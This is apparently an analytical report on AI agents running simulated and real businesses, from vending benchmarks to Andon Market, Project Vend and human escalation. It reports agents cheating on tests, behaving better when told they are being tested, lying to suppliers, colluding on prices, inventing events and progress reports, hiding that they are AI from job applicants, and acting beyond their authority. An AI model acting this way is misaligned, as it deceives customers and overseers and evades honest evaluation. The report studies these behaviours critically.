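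Agents didn't always keep cheating. On a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the big networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. A firm could therefore limit repeated cheating by starting each job with a fresh agent, though it would lose whatever the old one had learned.

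All the tasks were programming problems that no agent could pass without cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Real work is rarely set up this way, but something similar could happen in the print shop if one purchasing agent splits a £140 bill into two payments of £70, the payments system marks both as paid, and the next agent reads the record. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. No one has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

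### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version of the best-known test of running a business. An agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Suppliers may overcharge, change the terms after agreeing to a deal, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance after one simulated year, averaged over several runs. Each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

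GPT-6 Astra holds the highest score that Andon Labs has published, $15,515. GPT-6 Sol came second in September with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The scores don't include the cost of running the AI, which was $810 a run for Astra and $104 for Sol. Subtracting that cost reduces Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381.

Even the best of these agents earns only about a quarter of what a strong human strategy could make, which Andon Labs estimates at about $63,000 in the year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* repeats that figure. The record has been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000, though I wouldn't put much weight on a straight-line projection in this field.

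The models that do best keep working at a steady rate and get good prices from suppliers.

Some of them get those prices by lying. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda when it told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested and been refused. The second supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its own notes, so the practice stayed in its memory. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it has the highest score, so a model can do well without lying.

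### Competition and price-fixing

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another and trade, but each is scored on its own balance. In the four games that Andon Labs reported in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three had earned more when no other agents were competing at the location.

Agents can collude to avoid a price war. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a summer game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, was the only one of three to start price collusion in the Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of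 other simulations. It also planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

Not all newer models collude. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, though it continued to lie to suppliers and refuse refunds. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either. Switching models can therefore change how a company treats its competitors, even if the owner's instructions stay the same.

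### Real money and real customers

Two groups have recently tested agents on live businesses instead of simulations. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours with $350 and full control of a computer. It made several sound changes to the code, but spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing. The seven agents in a later 72-hour trial also earned nothing.

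Andon Labs began a larger test on 30 November 2026 and reported the results in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on Pion, with $1,000 per business, and had 77 hours to make a profit. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
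|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra won by doing very little business. It applied the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, and it spent only $65 per business on advertising. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) that Andon Labs said the model had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, but that this came more from pessimism than from data. Ranking by profit over three days favours such caution, because a new business normally spends money before it earns any.

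Fable's results are more useful for judging how far away a profit is. Most of its revenue came from energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. All its customers came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of clicks led to a purchase, against about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same average sale, its five businesses would have taken in about $1,640 and spent about $1,710, which is close to breaking even. That excludes the cost of fulfilling the extra orders and of the AI itself, which Andon Labs didn't publish. Eleven sales are also too few for a firm estimate.

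### Tests of ordinary paid work

Other tests break a company's work into separate assignments. OSWorld 2.0 measures how well an agent operates ordinary computer software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. If a job needed three such tasks in a row, and success on each were independent, Astra would finish it without help about 38% of the time.

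In GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, experts compare an AI's work with a professional's on assignments from 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released a month later, measures how many of 240 complete freelance projects an agent does well enough for a reasonable client to accept. The best agent at launch managed 2.5%. Newer models have long since passed both scores, but the gap between them shows that a model could produce a good document from a clear brief well before it could deliver a whole project that a client would pay for.

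TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm built at Carnegie Mellon University, dates from the same early period. The best agent completed 24% of the tasks, according to Tech.co's *A Fake Company Staffed Only With AI Agents Was a Total Disaster*. People still quote that figure as though it described current systems.

### What the tests leave out

Simulated customers follow a formula, which a model may be able to recall. Fable 5.2 recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that every product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and a customer's complaint was an exam question. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and finished 12th. But it made 11 of the 12 sales to real customers on Pion, so its low rank in the simulation was a poor guide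 to how well it could sell.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more honest than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The previous version's cheating barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial task. If the effect holds more widely, a company that relies on test results will underestimate how much its agents cheat in ordinary business.

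The tests also leave out most of the law. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, but in the Arena it adds to the bank balance, and there is no regulator to investigate it or rival to sue over it. Running the vending machine doesn't require a tax return, an employment contract or a licence either.

Simulated suppliers can be dishonest or late, but a real merchant, bank or landlord may ignore an email from a machine. Other companies set their own rules. Reid and colleagues point out that a firm can control every agent in its own system but loses that control once its agents deal with outsiders. The owner of the print shop can rewrite her purchasing agent's instructions, but she can't correct the merchant's agent or read its log.

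The tests also miss most of the long-term consequences of running a business. A simulated year can start again from $500, and the businesses on Pion ran for just over three days, too short a time for most returning customers, disputed card payments or tax bills to appear. One of Bottleneck Labs' agents, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them unwanted emails until one recipient complained in public. Bottleneck Labs could disable the account when the trial ended, but a company that meant to stay in business would still have to deal with the people it had emailed.

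## Shops, cafés and small businesses handed to agents

Besides the three-day trials on Pion, Andon Labs has let agents run shops for months at a time, first in Anthropic's offices and then on a shopping street in San Francisco. The shops are small and sometimes silly, but they give the fullest picture so far of what happens after an agent opens a business.

### Project Vend's first shop

Project Vend started with a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and took requests from staff over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes part of its instructions, which were to generate profits and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

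Claudius had an email tool that couldn't reach the outside world. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and also sent staff to restock the fridge. Phase one therefore hardly tested how an agent deals with suppliers, though it did test how it treats customers.

Claudius did parts of the job well. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It began accepting pre-orders for unusual items after an employee suggested the idea. It also refused orders for sensitive goods and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

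Claudius was much worse at pricing. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to high demand just once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a while, it also told people to send their payments to an account it had made up.

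Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed this was a problem and announced an end to discount codes, but resumed them within days. The shop's value fell over the trial, most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. After a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service and said it had signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after noticing the date and inventing a meeting at which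 security had explained everything as an April Fool's joke. An owner who read only the agent's notes would have been given this false explanation. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

Anthropic decided that it would not hire Claudius, but thought AI middle managers were plausibly on the way, since an agent only has to match human performance at a lower cost. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its team regularly intervened. One agent decided to sell credits at its happy-hour price, which amounted to borrowing from customers on terrible terms. After a customer asked the same agent to include a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message, it focused far more on those scores than on profit.

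### Newer models, more tools and a chief executive

Phase two went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that by December 2025 weekly losses had largely disappeared and the business had expanded to New York and London. But a great deal had changed between the two phases.

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 |
| Agents | One shopkeeper | A shopkeeper, a chief executive and a designer of merchandise |
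| Tools | Web search, notes, Slack, price changes | Also a web browser, customer records, the cost of each item in stock, payment links and reminders |
| Quoting a price | Often without any research | After checking costs and delivery times |
| Places | One fridge in San Francisco | Two machines in San Francisco, one in New York, one in London |
| Customers | Keen to extract discounts | Tired of asking for them |

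Nobody can tell which of these changes improved the results. Anthropic adjusted the system throughout, so the phases have no clear boundary, and it kept no shop on the old arrangement for comparison. The profits might have come from a better model or from showing the agent what it had paid for each item. Some of the improvement had nothing to do with the agents' decisions. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and began engraving tungsten cubes itself, which made it much easier to sell them at a profit. To separate the causes, Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones, with customers who behaved the same way each time.

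Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures. The agent had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, whereas before it had replied at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but both were more realistic. I find Anthropic's view plausible because the research step fixes the exact mistake Claudius made with the metal cubes, though it is still a judgement by the people who made the change.

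The new chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But when Claudius asked permission to be lenient with a customer, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which both meant losing the full price of a sale. Some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Cash's management.

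Cash did little good as Claudius's supervisor. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic blames this for the blind spots they shared, a weakness of having copies review one another's work. The merchandise agent, Clothius, was more successful. It helped by taking over a separate job, making T-shirts, hats and a popular branded stress ball, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.

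People still caught the worst mistakes. An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling any difference from the market price. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans this kind of contract. The two agents hadn't asked for help because they hadn't seen a problem.

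When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone. On another occasion, staff persuaded it that a colleague called Mihir had been elected chief executive, although the vote was only meant to choose the agent's name. The project's overseers had to take back control.

Such mistakes cost little because, even in phase two, Anthropic didn't give Claudius a way to pay for things, so the agent needed a person's approval for every purchase. The business made its phase two profits with people approving all its spending, carrying the boxes and stepping in when customers got the agents into trouble.

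### The Wall Street Journal's vending machine

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees had largely lost interest in tricking Claudius, so Anthropic put the agent in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters could try both the phase-one and phase-two versions. The agent had to order the machine's stock, set prices and make a profit, and reporters quickly learned to manipulate it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). They talked it into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

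This casts some doubt on the better results in Anthropic's offices, which came partly from customers who had stopped trying. Reporters looking for a story will argue with the machine for longer than most people buying a snack, but a shop that serves the public can't choose its customers. If one of them finds a sentence that gets the agent to give away goods and posts it online, it may work in every shop that uses the same model and instructions.

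### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop for the public. It signed a three-year lease on Union Street in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. Luna had to open the shop and make a profit, although the founders told reporters they didn't expect one (SFist, 2026).

According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna designed the shop's brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff. It manages the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and its credit card. The shop sells candles, prints, games and books, including *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's warning about machines that outgrow human control.

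Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, a recruitment site, and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them a job after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires (2026) counts three employees, including a part-timer who had been there from the start. Andon Labs legally employs all of them and guarantees their pay. The company said that, for now, nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

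Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that mentioning this in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". It therefore withheld the information because it would matter to people deciding whether to apply. A human recruiter might also leave out a bad boss or a long commute, but Luna was leaving out the fact that the boss would be an AI.

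Some of Luna's mistakes were harmless. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It picked a painter for the shopfront who turned out to be in Afghanistan. It drew its own logo differently each time. Losing the staff rota was more serious. The day after the opening, Luna had to email every employee to ask if someone could come in.

John Torous and Jill Noorily, from the psychiatry division of a Boston hospital, visited the shop in June while Luna was offline. Customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone in the shop. An employee was there, but staff weren't authorised to take any payment. The visitors spent about two weeks emailing Luna to buy two mugs, dealing with broken payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs were broken when they arrived.

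When Luna went offline, the shop had an employee on the premises but no human fallback, because nobody except Luna had any authority. The employee could see the customers, the mugs and the silent telephone, and could have solved the problem in a minute with a card reader.

Luna refers some problems to people at Andon Labs, whom it calls the Board. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. In one week it approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed deals to sell art on commission, and changed the staff schedule. It went to the Board when a checkout tool broke. Luna was replying to someone who had asked for logs that separated its decisions from people's. An agent's summary is a poor substitute for those logs, especially when the agent has forgotten its own actions before.

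### How much the shop is losing

Andon Market's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a TIME report. At that rate, about $7,800 a month, the original $100,000 would last about 13 months and run out less than halfway through the lease.

The real loss may be larger. The news digest Particle News puts the rent at about $7,500 a month and says that, early on, Luna had spent roughly $15,000 on stock and made about $2,000 in sales. Five months' rent and that stock come to $52,500, which is $13,700 more than the fall in the balance, before counting wages, the mural or the furniture. Either sales rose a lot after the opening or Andon Labs pays some of the bills from another account.

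Sales don't seem to have picked up much by September. A reporter from SFGate, a local news site, visited that month, and Slashdot's headline for the report was that the shop had no customers, sold nothing useful and was losing money fast. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on 2 December, shows an unlabelled figure of $26,247.21 on the shop's counter tablet. If that is the bank balance, the shop has lost another $35,000 since August. The tablet also shows that Luna now runs on Claude Fable 5.2, a far more capable model than the one that opened the shop, so its later results may be better evidence of what current agents can do.

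### The dismissal

On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed one of its employees. According to Pirate Wires, the company knew of no earlier case of an AI boss dismissing a human worker. People were involved at almost every step.

Six days before hiring the worker, Luna wrote a staff handbook. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article from The Decoder, the handbook called for a formal warning after three late arrivals without notice in 30 days, and dismissal if the lateness continued. Luna then lost track of the handbook. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one day when nobody else was working, the worker opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. Andon Labs also accused the worker of buying snacks on the company card, ignoring instructions and leaving the shop floor without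 permission.

The Next Web reports that over several months Luna gave the worker increasingly serious warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action under the employment contract. Luna had also told staff not to worry too much about being late, according to 凤凰网. An employee could reasonably have concluded that the rule didn't matter.

In the end, a member of Andon Labs' staff raised the problem and asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and review the worker's record against it. Luna then identified the pattern and recommended a formal warning. Staff replied that they had already spoken to the worker in person several times and that it hadn't helped, so Luna decided on dismissal. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* gives the same order of events.

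People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna had advised telling the worker in a conversation, so a person had to do it.

Luna's first answer followed the handbook more closely than the headlines suggest. The rules required a formal warning before dismissal, and Luna had no record of the conversations that staff had held in the shop. A central system misses this kind of local knowledge until somebody records it, and in this case that knowledge decided whether a person kept a job.

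It's harder to say whose decision this was. People escalated the case to the agent, rather than the reverse. They told it which rules to read and gave it another fact when it recommended a milder response. Luna still made a choice, and that choice was consistent with a policy it had written. But if Andon Labs staff would have rejected a warning and kept asking until Luna chose dismissal, the decision was effectively theirs. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made Claudius give in too easily to customers, and the same tendency could make an agent give in to its owner.

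Andon Labs was open about part of this. "Luna needed a nudge from us," it wrote, and The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes its admission that this was a single event. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. He said the company would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, and he thought it was neither.

The headlines gave the agent more credit. Katherine Li of Business Insider first reported the decision, according to The Next Web, and Perrigo (2026) covered it for TIME in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, was more sceptical, writing that the shop had no clear purpose except as a marketing tool for Andon Labs. He admitted that covering the story helped the company.

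The workers disagree about their boss. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". He wasn't upset by the dismissal, since the former colleague had been unreliable, and he worried more that Luna couldn't make the shop profitable. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that others found working under an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". The staff is too small for either view to be treated as typical.

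This case gives little support to the fear that an AI manager would be ruthless. Luna was neglectful: it forgot its own rules, let most of the late arrivals pass, and for months gave warnings that led to no formal action. When someone finally made it look at the rules, the matter moved from a recommended warning to dismissal in one exchange. Lax enforcement that suddenly turns strict can be as hard on employees as consistent strictness.

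### A café, a start-up and three acquired businesses

Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. According to Fortune, when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Petersson says the arrangement has no human "decision-makers", although people still make the coffee. The agent has had to handle permits and customers, and it has ordered the wrong supplies.

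It has also sent emails in employees' names. That could do more lasting damage than a bad order, because a supplier or official who receives one will assume a person wrote it and stands behind it. The employee may not know it exists. If something goes wrong later, the written record will show the wrong person as the sender.

HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff founded in 2025, used AI agents as co-founders, executives and staff. Ratliff wrote in Wired that his chief technology officer, an agent, phoned him with invented reports of finished user tests and faster software. When he mentioned a company retreat in passing, the agents kept talking about it because, like Claudius and Seymour Cash, they had no instruction to stop. They sent one another more than 150 messages and used up the credits that paid for their computing.

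HurumoAI later took on a human intern, who depended on an agent supervisor for instructions and feedback. This reversed the usual arrangement, in which people check the agents' work. HurumoAI's agents were known to make up progress reports, and a new employee has little chance of spotting one because she doesn't yet know what the real work looks like.

Skyfall is trying something closer to an ordinary business. By November 2026, its agent Steve-001 was running three acquired companies. The effect on revenue was mixed, and the owners kept some powers.

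An acquired company has a big advantage as a test because it already has customers and a history. An investigator can compare revenue after the agent takes over with revenue in the months before. A rise wouldn't prove that the agent caused it, since revenue may have been climbing already or a new owner may have put money in. Higher sales can also hide higher costs. Three companies with mixed results are too few to settle the matter, though a few dozen might be enough.

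### How much a handful of shops can tell us

Publicity affects all of these results, though not always in the same direction. People who read about an AI shopkeeper may come in to buy a souvenir or to see if they can make it fail. Neither group behaves like regular customers, and they may not return once the news passes. Curious applicants can also distort hiring, as the computer science students did.

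The shop's losses also have to be weighed against the publicity it brings Andon Labs, which tests agents for a living and announced in September that it was opening up its platform. A fall of $38,814 in the shop's bank balance is a modest price for coverage in TIME, Fortune and Business Insider. The company doesn't need the shop to make money, and may benefit more from an amusing failure than a dull success. This doesn't mean that it made anything up, but its willingness to keep a shop open is no evidence that an ordinary owner would.

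Most of the information comes from the companies running the trials. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Andon Labs have both been frank about embarrassing mistakes, which makes their accounts more believable. But they choose which mistakes to describe, and an unusual one, such as the onion contract, is more likely to be reported than a slightly late delivery. If Luna makes 30 decisions a day, that comes to about 4,500 over five months. The public has heard about perhaps a dozen that went wrong, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the true number is that low or more than a thousand.

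The number of interventions is also missing, and it matters more than the profit. A shop that earns $500 a month with one call to a person is a very different business from one that earns the same with a member of staff checking it every evening. Anthropic says its agents needed "a great deal of human support", and Andon Labs says its team intervened regularly, but neither has published how often people intervened or how many hours it took. Without those figures, readers can't work out how many shops one person could look after.

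There is also no human-run shop to compare it with. A new boutique in an expensive neighbourhood could easily lose money in its first five months under an experienced manager. Luna let 11 late arrivals pass, which looks bad, but many human managers also avoid difficult conversations.

The trials are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. One shop is enough to prove that an agent can make decisions for a real business, recruit people and keep trading for months, but also that it can forget a rule it wrote and that an employee standing next to the customer may have no power to help. A more useful trial would take a few similar shops, put agents in charge of half of them, and publish the full accounts and a record of every time a person stepped in.

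## People as the fallback: when agents hand over, and why it can fail

Anthropic and Andon Labs haven't published how often people stepped in at their shops. How often people should step in is easier to work out, at least on paper. An agent should hand a decision to a person when the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the cost of asking:

p × L > c

An agent should escalate a decision when pL > c, where p is the chance that the agent is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong decision, and c is the cost of a person's attention. If a reviewer costs £30 an hour and needs six minutes for a case, c is £3. The agent should then escalate a refund dispute where a mistake costs £100 if its chance of error is above 3%, and a contract where a mistake costs £10,000 if that chance is above 0.03%. An agent that is 99% sure of both should settle the refund alone and ask a person about the contract.

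This rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. If she is wrong with probability q, asking her prevents an expected loss of only (p − q) × L. When the agent would get a £100 refund wrong 5% of the time and she would get it wrong 4% of the time, asking her saves £1 on average but costs £3. The cost of attention also includes the delay while work waits for an answer. A customer can wait an hour for a refund, but a self-driving car that stops at a junction for advice blocks the traffic behind it.

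### When the agent misjudges its own chance of error

The agent has to estimate p itself, and the rule fails if the estimate is poor. Suppose it puts its chance of error on a £100 refund at 1% when the true figure is 10%. It expects to lose £1 by deciding alone, so it doesn't spend £3 on a reviewer, and the firm loses £10 on average. Overestimating p wastes at most £3 a case, but underestimating it can lose the firm the whole value of the decision.

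Language models often misjudge their own reliability, and Reid and colleagues list misstated confidence among their common faults. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from the same firm, gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If 200 of an agent's decisions depended on facts it didn't have, a 59% rate would mean 118 wrong guesses, and a 4% rate would mean eight.

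A model may behave differently in a company, where it can look things up, than it does in a quiz. Astra guesses freely at facts, but on Pion it asked for help too often. Gemini 4 Neon made up birth dates there, although it is from the same family as the two cautious models. A firm therefore has to measure error rates on its own cases, and it can also use approval gates for expensive actions.

### How many people the fallback needs

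Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 decisions a day and escalate 2% of them. If each of those 200 cases takes a person six minutes, the work takes 20 hours a day, or 2.5 people working eight hours each. Like the span formula, this calculation describes an average day. Now suppose a big supplier changes the layout of its invoices and the agents can't read the new ones. If the escalation rate rises to 20%, the company needs 25 people.

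If a fault sent 2,000 cases in one day to a company's three reviewers, who can handle 240 a day between them, 1,760 would still be waiting at the end of that day. Even if engineers fixed the fault overnight, the reviewers could clear only 40 old cases a day on top of the usual 200 new ones, so the backlog would last 44 working days. They could finish all 2,000 on the first day if they spent 43 seconds on each.

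People see the cases that agents escalate, but not the rest. If 0.5% of the 9,800 decisions that aren't escalated each day are wrong, 49 errors go unseen, and adding reviewers for escalated cases won't catch any of them. Goryachev recounts that at Andon Market, a staff member had to prompt the review that led to the dismissal because the agent had not followed up on the matter.

Having people check everything would close this gap, but it would take far more people. In DevOps Paradox's *Zero-Human Companies Still Need Humans* (2026), the software engineer Viktor Farcic describes building software with agents that can do a thousand things overnight. He needs about an hour to review each new feature, so he gets through five in an evening, and some features wait for days. To release a hundred a day, he would have to hire nineteen more people.

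### What waiting for failures does to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the human side of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which are often the hardest. They also expect the operator to notice when the machine fails, although even a motivated person can't keep close watch for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. To take over, the operator needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which a reviewer with six minutes for a case has no time to do.

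Skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge pointed out that the people then supervising automated plants had learned to do the work by hand, but later generations would not have. She concluded that the most reliable systems, because they rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training. An agent-run company could face the same problem within a few years. Its first exception handlers may be former bookkeepers and support staff who know what a normal case looks like, but their replacements will have seen only unusual cases.

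A study of colonoscopy in Poland suggests that even experts can become less skilled after they start using AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared 1,443 examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall. The doctors may also have kept their skill but got used to waiting for the AI to highlight growths.

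Frequent requests for approval don't keep people alert either. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that stopped with meaningless errors so often that its operators restarted it dozens or hundreds of times a day. When it really malfunctioned, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses. A reviewer who has approved 300 harmless payments may likewise approve a harmful one out of habit and then be blamed for it.

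Experiments with AI agents have found a similar weakness. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with agents on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agents did well when they had a good plan and people helped carry it out. But people easily trusted plans that only looked plausible.

Adding a person can make results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly on AI that gives advice. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. Escalation should avoid this by sending people only the cases they handle better than the agent, but that depends on the agent picking the right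 cases.

### Waymo's remote staff

Robotaxis already use people as the fallback at scale. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies about their remote staff. Nearly all said that a person gives advice when the vehicle requests it, and the vehicle's software determines how to use that advice. Tesla also lets remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

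Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest operation of the seven to publish its numbers. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. China long required about one person for every three cars, according to Human Progress, but has since loosened that rule. Waymo's cars were giving 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock provides 11,760 hours of staff time a week, so each ride could use less than two minutes of it on average, even if the staff were never idle.

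Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that each request from a car goes to any free remote worker with the right certificate, who answers within seconds and returns to the pool. The workers don't watch particular cars. Some requests are only to check whether a car is empty or clean, while others are for help finding a way around an obstacle. About half the staff work in the Philippines. A more senior team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing. The NTSB, the US transport safety investigator, found that after a Waymo car struck a student on foot in Santa Monica, a remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

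*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve the vast majority before anyone answers. It could have published the share of requests that people answered and how often the answer changed what the car did. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can work out its escalation rate.

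The human fallback can itself fail, as it did in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A Waymo car met a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

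The car had been right to stop and ask. Markey's office took the incident as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars reject dangerous advice. That assurance is more believable for advice the car can check, such as a suggested path where it detects a cyclist. Here the car asked about the bus because it was uncertain, so it had little basis for overruling the reply.

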